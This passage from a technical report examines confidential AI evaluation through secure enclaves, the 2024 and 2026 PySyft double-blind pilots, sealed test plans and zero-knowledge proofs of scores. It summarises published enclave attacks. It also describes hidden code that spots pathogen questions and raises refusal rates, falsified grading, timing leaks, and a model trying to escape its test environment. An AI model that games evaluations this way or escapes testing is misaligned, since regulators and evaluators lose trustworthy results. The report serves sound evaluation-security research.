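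A larger model has to be spread over several machines. The enclave's protection blocks the usual direct transfers between GPUs in different machines, so the data must pass through each machine's main processor, which is slower. Asad and Grunseid did not measure the slowdown. A new standard called TDISP could allow direct transfers, but the hardware and drivers they used did not yet support it. *AViD Workshop 2026* also concluded that current enclaves were not practical for the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes. For those models, an evaluator may have to choose between running a quantized copy in an enclave on one machine and running the original without an enclave.

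Loading the weights is also slower. In one test, the rate fell from 51.6 GB a second to 3.5. Even at the lower rate, filling one GPU's memory takes less than a minute, which hardly matters for a test that lasts an hour.

Such hardware is now fairly easy to rent. Lugani and Narjala (2026), in *Verifiable, private AI*, announced that Google had made H100 enclaves generally available in its service for joint work on secret data. Google was also previewing enclave-protected virtual machines with a newer type of GPU. Apple uses Google's enclaves with Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, the generation that includes the B200, for its private AI service. These are a vendor's statements about its own products, but they suggest that the 300-item test would no longer require experimental hardware.

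### What the parties still have to trust

The evaluator and the regulator must first trust the chip maker, because it issues the certificates. If it signed a false certificate or lost control of its signing keys, an ordinary computer could pass as an enclave, and neither of them could tell. They must also trust the firmware that isolates the enclave, which they usually can't rebuild from source. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) found only one open-source component in Nvidia's system, the driver module on the main processor, so its analysis had to rely on scattered documents and, for some parts, educated guesses.

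The cloud operator physically controls the machine and can stop a run at any moment. An enclave protects secrets and results but can't prevent this, so the run register should record aborted runs, with the reason.

One company can hold several roles in an enclave system. In the Cambridge prototype, AWS designed the enclave hardware, ran the data centre and signed the reports, so everyone had to trust it for all three. With an Intel enclave on Google's cloud, Intel signs the report and Google runs the machine. Lugani and Narjala explain that Google's customers can also have Intel's service check the reports before any keys are released. This removes Google from the check, but Intel then verifies reports that its own chips signed.

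Amazon, Google and Microsoft develop AI models and also rent out enclaves. If one of them tests its own model on its own cloud, the developer is also the cloud operator, so the evaluator should insist on a different cloud, or at least on an independent inspection of the machine.

### Published attacks

Researchers have repeatedly broken Intel and AMD enclaves since 2024. Some of the attacks require physical access to the machine. The Hacker News (2025) reported on Battering RAM, which an insider at a cloud company could use to compromise remote attestation. It also bypassed AMD's fixes for BadRAM, an attack less than a year old at the time. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD* reports that another attack, TEE.fail, works on newer machines and also defeats Nvidia's GPU protection, which relies on the main processor's enclave.

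Other attacks only require controlling the software that hosts the enclave, as every cloud operator does. In 2024, researchers at ETH Zurich showed this with Heckler, which worked against both Intel and AMD (SecurityWeek, *Confidential VMs Hacked via New Ahoi Attacks*). SecurityWeek also covered TDXDown, an attack on Intel's TDX. In *StackWarp*, Theobald (2026) announced a flaw in AMD processors from the first Zen generation to the fifth. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* reports another flaw in AMD's enclaves. Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026) published TDXRay, an attack on Intel's enclaves.

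| Attack | Access needed | Equipment | What failed | Vendor's reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TDXDown, 2024 | Control of the host software | None | Secrecy on Intel, including cryptographic keys | Intel updated TDX |
| Battering RAM, October 2025 | Physical, for a limited time | Under $50 | Secrecy, integrity and attestation | Intel called it out of scope |
| TEE.fail, October 2025 | Physical, plus control of the operating system | Under $1,000 | Attestation keys on Intel and AMD, and through them Nvidia's protection | Intel and AMD called it out of scope |
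| StackWarp, January 2026 | Control of the host software | None | Integrity on AMD | AMD rated it low severity and issued patches |
| Fabricked, April 2026 | Control of the host software | None | Secrecy and attestation on AMD | AMD issued patches |
| TDXRay, April 2026 | Control of the host software | None | Secrecy of prompts on Intel | Intel said software in the enclave can prevent it |

Theft of an attestation key does the most damage to a sealed plan. The thief can run any program on an unprotected computer and sign a report that passes every check. The thief could then read the 300 items the evaluator sends and choose the score the regulator receives.

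TDXRay mainly threatens the evaluator, because the prompts it exposes would be the secret items in a sealed evaluation. Hornetz and colleagues recovered users' prompts to language models by observing the main processor, so protecting the GPU did not help. They also built a hardened replacement for the vulnerable software and found the slowdown acceptable. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) likewise suggests protective programming inside the enclave. The evaluator should therefore check that the evaluation program includes this protection, because a firmware update alone won't add it.

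Intel said that Battering RAM, a physical attack, was outside the scope of what its memory encryption was meant to protect, and repeated this for the later TEE.fail attack in *TEE.fail* (2025). That may be reasonable for a customer who rents from a cloud company with guarded buildings, but it is a poor fit for a test in the developer's own data centre. Schneier (2025) notes in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that TEE.fail also requires compromising the core of the operating system, but the machine's owner already controls that.

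Updates don't solve this problem. The Hacker News reported that the TEE.fail researchers extracted keys from fully updated machines. The practical answer is to put the machine in a guarded building that neither the developer nor the evaluator controls. *AViD Workshop 2026* also suggests enclosures that prevent tampering, or at least detect and record it.

Patches help against software attacks, but they can arrive late. The Zurich researchers told AMD about Fabricked in August 2025, and AMD published its advisory in April 2026. If someone had exploited the flaw in between, a forged report would have passed the checks available at the time. A certificate should therefore name the processor and its firmware version, so that the regulator can check whether a newly discovered flaw affects them. The transparency log limits the damage from keys stolen later. A thief who gets a key in 2027 can sign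 a false statement, but can't insert it into the log for 2026.

### Running the plan on two vendors' hardware

Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the protocol separately on enclaves from several vendors, so that each relying party can choose which vendor to trust. Bicakci also recommends several vendors for high-stakes decisions. Using several vendors gives the regulator more confidence in the result but puts both sides' secrets at greater risk.

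Suppose each of two vendors' enclaves has a 5% chance of being broken during the test. With one enclave, an attacker has a 5% chance of being able to forge the result and a 5% chance of being able to read the secrets. With two, a forger has to break both to make the results agree, which has a chance of

0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%.

But a thief needs only one, so the chance of a leak almost doubles:

1 − 0.95² = 9.75%.

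The first figure is probably too optimistic, because the two enclaves may share a weakness. The TEE.fail attack worked on both Intel and AMD, and an Intel machine and an AMD machine may both use Nvidia's GPUs. The plan also has to specify how far the two scores may differ, since processors can round differently and change a few answers. If one enclave reports 112 and the other 113, the regulator can accept both. If they report 112 and 125, the regulator knows that something went wrong but can't tell which score is right.

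A second vendor makes sense when a false result would do more harm than a leak, for example when testing a small open-weight model on a private set of harmless puzzles. If the questions are about pathogens, a leak could do lasting harm. The evaluator could run only the least sensitive items on the second machine, but an attacker who had broken the first could then falsify the answers to the more sensitive items. The developer would still have to send its weights to both machines, which it would probably refuse to do with a frontier model. The regulator would then need an auditor to re-run a sample as the second check.

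## What the 2024 and 2026 enclave pilots showed

Two pilots have looked into whether two organisations would trust enclave hardware with their secrets, which speed tests can't show. Both used PySyft, a Python library from OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds software for studying data its owners won't hand over.

### The 2024 rehearsal

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the first pilot, which OpenMined ran in 2024 with staff of the UK AI Safety Institute and Anthropic. The pilot used no real secrets. GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for one of Anthropic's own models, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset, stood in for the institute's secret test. The enclave ran in Microsoft's Azure cloud on a machine with an AMD processor and an Nvidia H100 GPU.

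Each organisation set up its own server holding the asset to be protected and a mock with the same format but invented contents. A researcher could write the evaluation code using only the mocks, then submit it with rules about which assets it could use, how it would run and who would get the result. Staff at both organisations reviewed the code and could check the enclave's attestation themselves before signing their approval. The enclave then received the protected assets over encrypted connections, ran the code, sent the result to the researcher and shut down.

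The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call. Moving the assets, running the model and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds, about 4% of the total. The participants spent the other 27 minutes preparing the computation and agreeing to it.

The 4% figure would not hold for a real test, because five questions are almost no work for an H100. The 300-item evaluation would take a protected GPU about an hour. Nobody has to watch it run, but a review takes up staff time at both organisations and has to start again if someone changes the code.

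The 28 minutes also exclude everything that happened before the call. The researchers listed the time each organisation needed for internal approval as something to assess, but their report gives no figure for it. Lawyers and security staff would probably need weeks to approve a test with real weights and real questions about pathogens. *Double Blind Evals*, the 2026 paper by Trask and colleagues, names legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck, but it cites the 2024 pilot for this and gives no timings of its own. The claim is plausible, but the only published measurement behind it comes from a single call between willing partners.

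Participants in 2024 asked for something simpler than pages of technical detail, like a browser's lock icon for secure websites. That would suit a customer who only wants to know whether the checks succeeded. A regulator would still need the details, because a lock icon doesn't show which model ran or which plan the evaluation followed.

The rehearsal also did not test the hardest part of the problem. The reviewers could read all the code, including GPT-2's architecture, which was already public. A developer with a proprietary model would not give reviewers that access.

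### The 2026 test of a Gemini model

On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a double-blind evaluation of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with real secrets on both sides. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* explains that AVERI tested the model first, followed by Singapore's AI Safety Institute.

| Organisation | What it supplied or did |
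|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | The weights and the inference code |
| Google Cloud | A machine with an Intel processor and one H100 with 80 GB of memory, and the attestation service |
| OpenMined | PySyft |
| MLCommons | Unreleased AILuminate prompts for the first run |
| AVERI | Ran the first evaluation and graded the answers |
| Singapore's AI Safety Institute | Ran the second evaluation with its own secret prompts |

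The MLCommons prompts came from the benchmark's reserve, so no model had ever processed them. They covered weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Sending them through Google's ordinary interface would have ended their secrecy. The Singapore institute used prompts meant to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore's context. The paper gives little other detail about that run.

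PySyft's usual workflow has one owner and one visitor. According to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025), a researcher proposes a question from a distance and the model's owner approves it. In OpenMined's *Review Code Request*, a tutorial, the researcher is Rachel and the owner is Owen, who logs in to a cancer research centre's server to review her code. A double-blind evaluation has two owners, so each has to approve what the other submits. Trask and colleagues set out the procedure in seven steps:

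1. The developer gathers its weights and inference code, the evaluator gathers its prompts and evaluation code, and they agree to work together.
2. One of them rents and starts the enclave. That party can switch it off but has no other special power over it.
3. Each party asks the enclave for a signed hash of its software and checks it.
4. If their programs have to fit together closely, each uploads a mock for the other to work with. A standard interface makes this unnecessary.
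5. Each uploads its real assets and its code, with the secret passages of the code redacted.
6. Each receives the other's redacted code, with an attestation of which functions the hidden passages call, and decides whether to approve it.
7. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the code and sends the result to whichever party or parties they chose.

Both parties upload their secrets in step 5, before they approve the code in step 6, so they rely on PySyft to run nothing without both approvals. They also have to review the code carefully before approving it. GitLab's security advisory *CVE-2026-31220* (2026) warns that PySyft versions up to 0.9.5 ran approved code without checking it for dangerous operations or properly isolating it, though the 2026 pilot used a later version.

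The paper is inconsistent about what left the enclave. Its diagram shows only aggregate metrics going to the evaluator, but in its description of the AILuminate run, AVERI decrypted the outputs and its staff evaluated them, which suggests that AVERI received the full answers. OpenMined adds that Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the responses.

The enclave could only provide evidence about work done inside it. If AVERI graded the answers on its own computers, someone who distrusted AVERI would have no more evidence about the score than after an ordinary test. The score might also differ from an official one. According to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, the official test uses a tuned group of evaluation models to judge the answers, and the paper on the pilot doesn't say whether AVERI's staff used the same models.

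The paper reports no scores, number of prompts or running time. It says the enclave adds less than 5% overhead, but that figure comes from a 2023 Nvidia blog post. The 2024 report also cites a figure below 5% without measuring it. An overhead below 5% is not a finding of either pilot, and it is well below the slowdown that Wang and colleagues measured on an H100.

### Approving code that nobody may read

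Before AVERI sends its prompts, it needs to know that Google's inference code won't copy them out of the enclave, but it can't simply read that code, which contains trade secrets. Google has the same problem with any evaluation code that AVERI wants to hide.

Trask and colleagues point out that even secret code consists of small, ordinary operations. A developer may have a secret way of combining two layers of a model, but each step is an addition or a multiplication that anyone can look up in the manual of PyTorch, an open-source library for neural networks. None of these operations sends data anywhere, so hidden code that uses only them can't either.

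The developer therefore submits its code with the secret passages blacked out. A program called syft-restrict checks that these passages call only functions on an allow-list, none of which use the network or write data where something else could send it out. For example, the evaluator might see a line that reads the prompt, then a blacked-out passage marked "calls only add and multiply", then a line that picks the next token. The evaluator can also submit redacted code, which is checked against an allow-list that protects the weights.

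This approach greatly reduces what each side has to trust without checking, but it depends on the list being right. PyTorch also has functions that save files, and if one of those got onto the list, hidden code could save the prompts to a disk for another program to collect. The checker also has to make sure that "add" refers to PyTorch's addition function, because Python lets a programmer give the same name to a different function.

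Even with a perfect list, some information could still leak. Hidden code could do extra multiplications whenever a prompt mentions anthrax, making those answers slower. The machine's owner can't read the encrypted traffic between the processor and the GPU, but can see when it starts and stops. The owner might then work out which of the 300 items concern anthrax, though not what they ask. Padding every answer to the same length of time would prevent this but slow the test. According to the 2024 report, the timing of messages between GPUs in a large cluster could similarly reveal details of a proprietary model.

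If the evaluator receives full answers instead of a single score, its hidden code could also hide the developer's secrets in those answers. The 300-item test's 600,000 tokens could hold about a megabyte, a tiny part of a model but enough for its system prompt and many of its settings. The developer should therefore insist on reading the code that writes the output.

The allow-list also doesn't prevent hidden code from distorting the results. A neural network is built almost entirely from additions and multiplications, so a hidden passage of code could contain a small network that recognises questions about pathogens and makes a refusal more likely. A model that would have solved 125 of the 300 items might then solve 40. Nothing would leave the enclave, every function would be on the list, and the hash of the weights would match. Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests in a similar way, using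 software that detected the test and changed how the engine ran. An evaluator's hidden grading code could also count 112 correct answers as 125.

A sealed plan can make this kind of cheating harder. The developer can commit to a hash of its inference code as well as its weights, and an auditor can read the hidden passages under a confidentiality agreement. The auditor would see some of the developer's secrets but not need any test items for this part of the work.

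### Where the pilot fell short of its design

The paper's first half describes how a double-blind evaluation should work, and its discussion lists several places where the pilot did something weaker.

| The design | The 2026 pilot | Who has to be trusted as a result |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden code calls only functions on an allow-list | The evaluators could not inspect all of Gemini's code or check it against a list | Google, for the unchecked code |
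| Anyone can rebuild the software above the firmware and get the same hash | Outsiders can't rebuild the enclave's operating system exactly, because each build needs a private signing key | Google, and whoever validated its build process |
| Each party checks the attestation itself | Google's services signed and verified the attestation | Google |

The unchecked code matters most because the paper proposed the allow-list to handle code that nobody may read. Gemini's software uses Google's own versions of some operations, and the team judged that replacing them with open-source ones would take too much engineering for this project. Google told AVERI about this, and AVERI accepted the arrangement. The pilot therefore doesn't show that allow-lists work for a complete proprietary model.

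The set-up also gave some protection by having the model server communicate through Unix domain sockets, which connect programs on the same machine without using a network. But these sockets don't stop a program from also opening a network connection, and the enclave needed one at the start to stream in the weights. A stricter version could cut all outside connections once both sides had loaded their material, and reopen them only to release the result.

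Trask and colleagues also speculate that if a model that was good at hacking tried to change its own weights or escape its test environment, the enclave's hash would no longer match and the machine would stop immediately. That doesn't follow from the mechanism they describe, which hashes each layer of software as it loads. They warn that an administrator who could log in might change the code after the enclave had issued its signed hash. Detecting a model's attempt would require something that keeps checking during the run.

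### Google as developer and cloud operator

The assumption that the cloud provider and the chip maker won't collude is reassuring when the cloud provider is not involved in the test. In the 2026 pilot, the cloud provider was Google, the company from which AVERI and the Singapore institute wanted to hide their prompts. The 2024 rehearsal was better in this respect because Microsoft, which ran the machine, was neither the developer nor the evaluator.

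No outsider reported on the 2026 pilot either. Half of the paper's 30 authors list Google as an affiliation, including the lead author, who also lists OpenMined. The other authors come from the organisations that took part. This is normal for an engineering report, and the authors are open about the weaknesses. But the paper describes no attempt to break the system. The evidence would be much stronger if an independent team had controlled the host machine for a week and failed to learn any of the prompts.

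The model was also small and no longer new. Epoch AI's *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (Jun 2025)* dates the preview release to June 2025, 14 months before the announcement. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Model Evaluation* (2026) shows that Google was already testing a later Flash-Lite model in March 2026. Google and OpenMined call the model in the pilot "frontier class", which is generous for one this small and old. Its weights were less valuable to a thief than those of Google's best model, so Google's willingness to load them doesn't show that it would load its best model's weights.

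Memory also limits model size in practice, because a single 80 GB GPU can hold at most 40 billion parameters at 16 bits each. The paper's planned next step is to connect many machines with encrypted links.

Both pilots used a test in which a model receives a prompt and writes an answer. Many dangerous-capability tests now use agents that run programs or browse the web. An agent on the web needs the outgoing connections that a double-blind enclave is supposed to block, so the evaluator would have to build a copy of the relevant websites inside the enclave, which neither pilot tried.

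The 2026 pilot did show that a large developer would let an outside party's secret test run against its proprietary weights, and that two evaluators would send prompts they had never released. OpenMined credits Google's security, legal and engineering staff with taking the new system seriously. Since those departments have agreed once, getting their agreement should be easier next time.

### What a sealed plan would add

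According to the 2026 paper, the arrangement kept the prompts and weights secret. The paper includes no claim that anyone fixed a test plan beforehand or followed one. Its account of the pilot would be true even if AVERI had chosen the prompts on the day of the test and the grading rules later that day.

To support the stronger claim, the evaluator would first have to publish the root of a sealed plan. The paper doesn't explain how the prompts were selected. A beacon value could determine which prompts are drawn from the whole reserve, once the developer had committed to its weights and inference code.

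PySyft's approval step is a convenient place to enforce this. If the evaluation code contained the root, the developer would see it during review. Once both parties had approved the code, neither could substitute another plan without asking the other to approve new code.

PySyft could also help count the runs, because in the 2024 pilot both organisations received a log of all actions in the project. A relying party can't see that log, so a public run register would have to copy the relevant entries, including any runs that the party renting the enclave had stopped.

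Grading would need the biggest change. The simplest method is to put an open-weight grader in the enclave and have the enclave sign the score together with the root and the hashes. If human experts have to grade, the enclave should sign a commitment to all 300 answers before it releases them. The experts then sign their grades, and an auditor can check that each of those 300 answers has a grade. Without that commitment, an evaluator could discard a few unfavorable answers after they left the enclave.

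None of this requires new hardware. Moving the test to a cloud the developer doesn't run may be harder to arrange, because Google would have to load its weights onto a competitor's machines. A government laboratory or another neutral site might be easier for both sides to accept.

### The NIST agreement

A government body is already working with OpenMined on related questions. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* announced a research agreement on 27 March 2026, five months before Google DeepMind presented its pilot. The NIST centre that signed it has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

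The two organisations will use PySyft to study evaluations in which the data, the model or the test must stay confidential. NIST expects the work to inform voluntary standards. The announcement doesn't name a model or set a date for a test. It lists effects on the workforce and productivity as examples of what to measure, rather than dangerous capabilities.

It may take a while to produce anything. The same centre announced a partnership with Scale AI in February 2025, and FedScoop reported the first benchmark from it about 20 months later. But a standard could help sealed plans even without mentioning them. If NIST specified what a confidential evaluation must record, such as the model hash, the software measurement and the number of runs, an evaluator would only have to add the root of the plan.

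## Proving a result with a zero-knowledge proof

A regulator who accepts a signed score from an enclave has to trust the chip maker. With a zero-knowledge proof, the regulator can check the score on an ordinary computer without learning anything about the weights or the test items. But with the usual methods, whoever computes the proof must know both the developer's secrets and the evaluator's.

### What the prover claims to know

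Three values are public: a commitment to the weights (c_W), the published root of the sealed plan (c_P) and the score (s). The prover claims to know weights W, a plan P and salts r_W and r_P that satisfy these equations:

H(W, r_W) = c_W

H(P, r_P) = c_P

G(M(W, x₁), y₁) + … + G(M(W, xₙ), yₙ) = s

| Symbol | Meaning | Public or secret |
|---|---|---|
| H | The commitment function, which for the plan includes all the rounds of the Merkle tree | Public |
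| W, r_W | The weights and their salt | Secret |
| P, r_P | The plan and its salts | Secret |
| n | The number of items, 300 in the running example | Public |
| xᵢ, yᵢ | Prompt number i and its entry in the answer key, both part of P | Secret |
| M | The inference program, so M(W, xᵢ) is the model's answer to prompt xᵢ | Public |
| G | The scorer, which gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one | Public |
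| s | The number of correct answers, for example 112 | Public |

The prover has to prove that it knows the secrets, because proving only that they exist would show almost nothing. A hash function maps an unlimited number of files to a limited number of strings, so in principle many other files match c_W, although nobody knows how to find one. In a proof of knowledge, a prover that can convince the verifier must have the secrets, meaning that a program called an extractor could recover them by running the prover repeatedly.

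The circuit is public, and so is any program built into it. The evaluator can hide the answer key because it is fed in as data. To hide the scoring program too, the evaluator would have to feed it in as data and build an interpreter into the circuit, which would make the circuit much larger. The practical choice is therefore to make the scoring program public and keep the answer key secret.

The prover can also hide the exact score. If the last equation ends in "< 120" instead of "= s", the regulator learns only that the model stayed below the danger mark. The equations don't include a date or the number of runs, so the regulator still needs the timestamp and the run register.

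### A toy proof

Take a model with two weights, w₁ = 2 and w₂ = −1, and a test with three items. Each item has two features, a and b, and a correct label y, which is 0 or 1. The model computes z = w₁a + w₂b and predicts 1 if z ≥ 0 and 0 otherwise.

| Item | a, b | Label y | z | Prediction | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| 2 | 1, 3 | 0 | −1 | 0 | Yes |
| 3 | 2, 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 | No |

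The score is 2, and the prover has to show this without revealing the weights, features or labels.

Proof systems calculate with whole numbers modulo a large prime. This example uses 97, so −1 becomes 96. Addition and multiplication work as usual, but numbers modulo a prime have no sign, so the circuit can't directly test whether z is negative. It adds 8 to z and writes the result in four binary digits. If z lies between −8 and 7, the top digit is 1 exactly when z is zero or more, so that digit is the prediction.

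The circuit has ten constraints for each item. In the table, d₀ to d₃ are the binary digits, and k is 1 if the prediction is correct.

| Constraint | Purpose | Values for item 3 (mod 97) |
|---|---|---|
| u = w₁ × a | Multiply | 4 = 2 × 2 |
| v = w₂ × b | Multiply | 96 = 96 × 1 |
| t = u + v + 8 | Add and shift | 11 = 4 + 96 + 8 |
| d × (d − 1) = 0, once for each digit | Make each digit 0 or 1 | 1, 1, 0, 1 |
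| t = d₀ + 2d₁ + 4d₂ + 8d₃ | Make the digits spell t | 11 = 1 + 2 + 0 + 8 |
| y × (y − 1) = 0 | Make the label 0 or 1 | 0 × 96 = 0 |
| 2 × d₃ × y = k − 1 + d₃ + y | Compare prediction and label | 0 = 0 − 1 + 1 + 0 |

One more constraint, k₁ + k₂ + k₃ = 2, fixes the score at 2 and brings the number of constraints to 31. The full circuit also recomputes both commitments, which takes far more constraints than this tiny classifier, and limits the size of the weights and features. Without those limits, a weight of 48 and a feature of 2 would give 96, which the circuit would treat as −1.

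Each constraint can take the form of one sum multiplied by another, with a third sum as the result. Ozdemir and Boneh (2022), in *Experimenting with Collaborative zk-SNARKs*, write such a system as

(Aq) ∘ (Bq) = Cq.

Here q is the list of all public and secret values, the matrices A, B and C pick out the values that enter each constraint, and ∘ multiplies two lists entry by entry.

Sending q to the verifier would give away the secrets, so the prover encodes it in polynomials. Let E be a polynomial whose value at 1 is the difference between the two sides of constraint 1, whose value at 2 is the difference for constraint 2, and so on up to 31. All the constraints hold exactly when E is a multiple of

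Z(X) = (X − 1)(X − 2) … (X − 31),

which means that E(X) = Z(X) × Q(X) for some polynomial Q. The prover commits to its polynomials, and the verifier picks a random point r and checks the equation only there. One point is enough because two different polynomials of degree D agree at D points at most. With a degree of four million and a prime near 2²⁵⁶, a false claim would pass by luck about once in 10⁷⁰ tries. The prover also mixes in random numbers so that the values at r reveal nothing about the secrets.

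The prover can avoid exchanging messages with the verifier by computing r as a hash of everything it has committed to so far, which is called the Fiat–Shamir step. The result is a zk-SNARK, a short proof that anyone can check without contacting the prover.

### The first proofs of whole evaluations

South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, present what they describe as the first end-to-end demonstration of evaluation proofs for arbitrary machine-learning models. They used ezkl, an open-source toolkit from a company where two of them worked. The procedure has five steps:

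1. The developer saves the model in ONNX, a standard file format, and ezkl translates each operation into constraints.
2. A setup program produces two keys for the circuit: a large proving key for the developer and a verification key of a few kilobytes for everyone else.
3. The developer runs the model on the test data in the ordinary way and rounds the inputs and outputs to the number format of the circuit.
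4. For each item, the developer computes a proof, with the weights as a secret input and the item as a public one. The proof comes with the model's output and a hash of the weights.
5. The developer packages the proofs for publication.

The researchers did this for eight models. The smallest was a regression with about 30 parameters, and the largest was part of an image generator, with about a million. The language model had 250,000. Generating proofs was too slow for anything near the size of a frontier model, so the method is not yet usable for testing dangerous capabilities.

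They describe three ways to package the proofs:

| Package | What a reader receives | What it leaks | Extra work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bundle | Every output with its own proof | All the outputs, which someone could use to train a copycat model | Almost none |
| Combined proof | Every output with one proof for all | The same outputs | An aggregation circuit, which can become quite large |
| Proof of the score | The score with one proof | The score | A custom aggregation circuit, and someone to check its scoring code |

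All three also reveal the general architecture of the model, such as whether it is a transformer.

The bundle reveals all the outputs, which can be useful. An outsider could use the outputs of a face-recognition test to work out whether the model is less accurate for some groups of people, even if the developer published only the overall accuracy. But the outputs of a pathogen test may themselves be dangerous, so a sealed plan for such a test needs the proof of the score instead.

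That proof is hardest to make for models that write long answers. This system needs one proof for each token a language model writes, so the 300-item evaluation would need about 600,000 proofs. The aggregation circuit would have to check every proof and confirm that each token followed from the ones before it. If the model writes code, as in one of the researchers' benchmarks, the circuit must also prove what happens when the code runs. South and colleagues published the generated code in such cases and left keeping it private as a harder problem.

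*Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes a system for language models that composes proofs recursively, meaning one proof confirms that earlier ones were valid. The final proof is the same size regardless of the model's size. The system also has circuits for hash functions and Merkle trees, which would be needed for a sealed plan's root.

### When the test items are secret too

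South and colleagues treat the test data as public, so any reader can see what the model had to do. With a sealed plan, the test data is part of the prover's secret input, so the proof has to establish more.

Each item's proof must now show that the item belongs to the plan. The proof can contain a salted commitment to the item instead of the item itself, along with the item's position from 1 to 300. The aggregation circuit then checks that every position appears exactly once and that all the items lead to the published root. Without these checks, a developer who wanted a low score could prove the model's worst answer 300 times.

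The reader also cannot judge the test. A root could conceal 300 copies of a question that no model can answer, and the proof of a low score would still be valid. South and colleagues accept that a result on a private benchmark is uninformative by itself. They suggest using the same hidden benchmark to compare two models, or publishing separate proofs of facts about it. For example, the evaluator could prove that all 300 items are different. A circuit cannot check whether the questions are good, so the expert who reviews the plan before sealing should also sign the root.

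### One prover, two sets of secrets

When the test is public, the developer knows everything the proof requires. In a double-blind evaluation, the developer knows only W and the evaluator knows only P, but a basic zk-SNARK requires one party to hold all the secret data. Ozdemir and Boneh list this requirement as one of the two main limitations of zk-SNARKs, along with the amount of computation that proving takes.

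The easiest solution is to show the items to the developer at the last moment. The developer first commits to its weights and agrees to the circuit. A beacon value then selects 300 of the pool's 2,000 items, and the evaluator sends them to the developer, who runs the model and proves the score. The developer has had no chance to train on those items, and the regulator and the public never see them. But the developer can keep the 300 items, so the pool lasts only six tests. A developer who dislikes the score could also claim the proof program crashed. The run register should therefore record when the developer received the items.

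A trusted intermediary could compute the proof instead. NIST, for example, already receives models and datasets for its sequestered testbed. The intermediary would still see all the secrets, so it would have to be trusted to keep them. But nobody would have to trust it to report the score honestly, as they would an auditor who signs an opinion.

A secure enclave could play the same role. An attacker who broke the enclave could then steal the weights and the items but couldn't forge the score, because the regulator would check the proof instead of the chip's signature. This would remove the worst consequence of a stolen attestation key. However, the enclave would have to compute the proof as well as run the model, and proving takes far longer.

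*pvCNN* (2022), a scheme for testing image-recognition networks, avoids a trusted intermediary by keeping the test data encrypted. The tester publishes a commitment to the test data and stores the data under homomorphic encryption, which lets others calculate with data they can't read. The developer downloads the encrypted data, runs part of the network on it and proves that it did so correctly. The proof is essential because homomorphic encryption alone doesn't show that anyone did the right calculation, as Peng and colleagues note. Homomorphic encryption is also very slow, which is a serious obstacle for a language model.

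### Proving jointly

Ozdemir and Boneh propose a collaborative zk-SNARK, a single proof that the parties compute together using multi-party computation. This method lets the parties calculate with their secret inputs without showing them to each other.

The calculation uses shares, much like the split encryption key in escrow. To hide the toy model's first weight, 2, the developer keeps the random number 60 and sends the evaluator 39, because 60 + 39 = 99 = 2 (mod 97). The evaluator splits the first feature of item 3, which is also 2, in the same way. Adding two shared numbers is easy, since each side adds its own shares. Multiplying them takes some preparation. Beforehand, a protocol gives both sides shares of two random numbers, g and h, and of their product. Suppose that g = 10 and h = 20, so gh = 200 = 6 (mod 97). With w for the weight and a for the feature, the two sides reveal w − g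 = −8 and a − h = −18. They can then compute the product from

w × a = gh + (w − g)h + (a − h)g + (w − g)(a − h)

= 6 − 160 − 180 + 144 = −190 = 4 (mod 97).

The answer is 2 × 2, as it should be, and each side holds only a share of it. The developer knows its own weight, so it can work out g, but it can't find the evaluator's feature without knowing h.

Ozdemir and Boneh prove that the joint proof is secure against t dishonest provers whenever the ordinary proof system is secure and the joint protocol protects its secrets against t dishonest parties. *Collaborative CP-NIZKs* (2024) states the same theorem for proofs that need not be short.

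Joint proofs were surprisingly fast in their experiments. Over a connection of 3 gigabits a second, a joint proof took about as long as an ordinary one when most of the provers were honest, and about twice as long when all but one could be dishonest. If a developer and an evaluator were the only provers, they would need the slower version, because neither can assume that the other is honest.

But these figures cover only the making of the proof. Before that, the two sides have to run the model jointly so that every intermediate value exists as shares. Ozdemir and Boneh concentrate on proving because, for a single prover, running the computation usually takes less work than proving it. They acknowledge that most computations slow down by orders of magnitude when several parties run them securely. The factor of two leaves out this joint run, which could easily take most of the computing time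 for a language model. Ozdemir and Boneh's example applications are health statistics, credit scores and bank audits, which are much simpler than a neural network.

A later scheme made joint proving faster but needed one powerful server to do most of the computation. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) regard that server as a bottleneck and propose a more scalable version. The developer and the evaluator could also hand their shares to a few independent servers and go offline, as Ozdemir and Boneh suggest for groups with many members. The weights would then stay secret only as long as the servers didn't collude.

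Joint proofs still have three weaknesses for a sealed plan. Either side can stop the protocol, possibly after learning the score, which is another reason to register each run before it starts. Someone who enters false data also learns whether the combined secrets still satisfy the equations, but this is of little use because the commitments make any substitute for the real weights or items fail. Most importantly, a joint proof shows only that the provers together know the secrets, so it would look the same if the evaluator had emailed the items to the developer a month earlier.

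*Holding Secrets Accountable* (2024) offers a compromise for models that several servers run jointly. The servers first check the model against its commitment. They then compute the answer and either prove it or sign commitments to the input and output. If they only sign, the regulator has to trust them for the result, but a later audit can check the committed input and output. Signing might suit a test too large to prove in full.

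### How a false proof could pass

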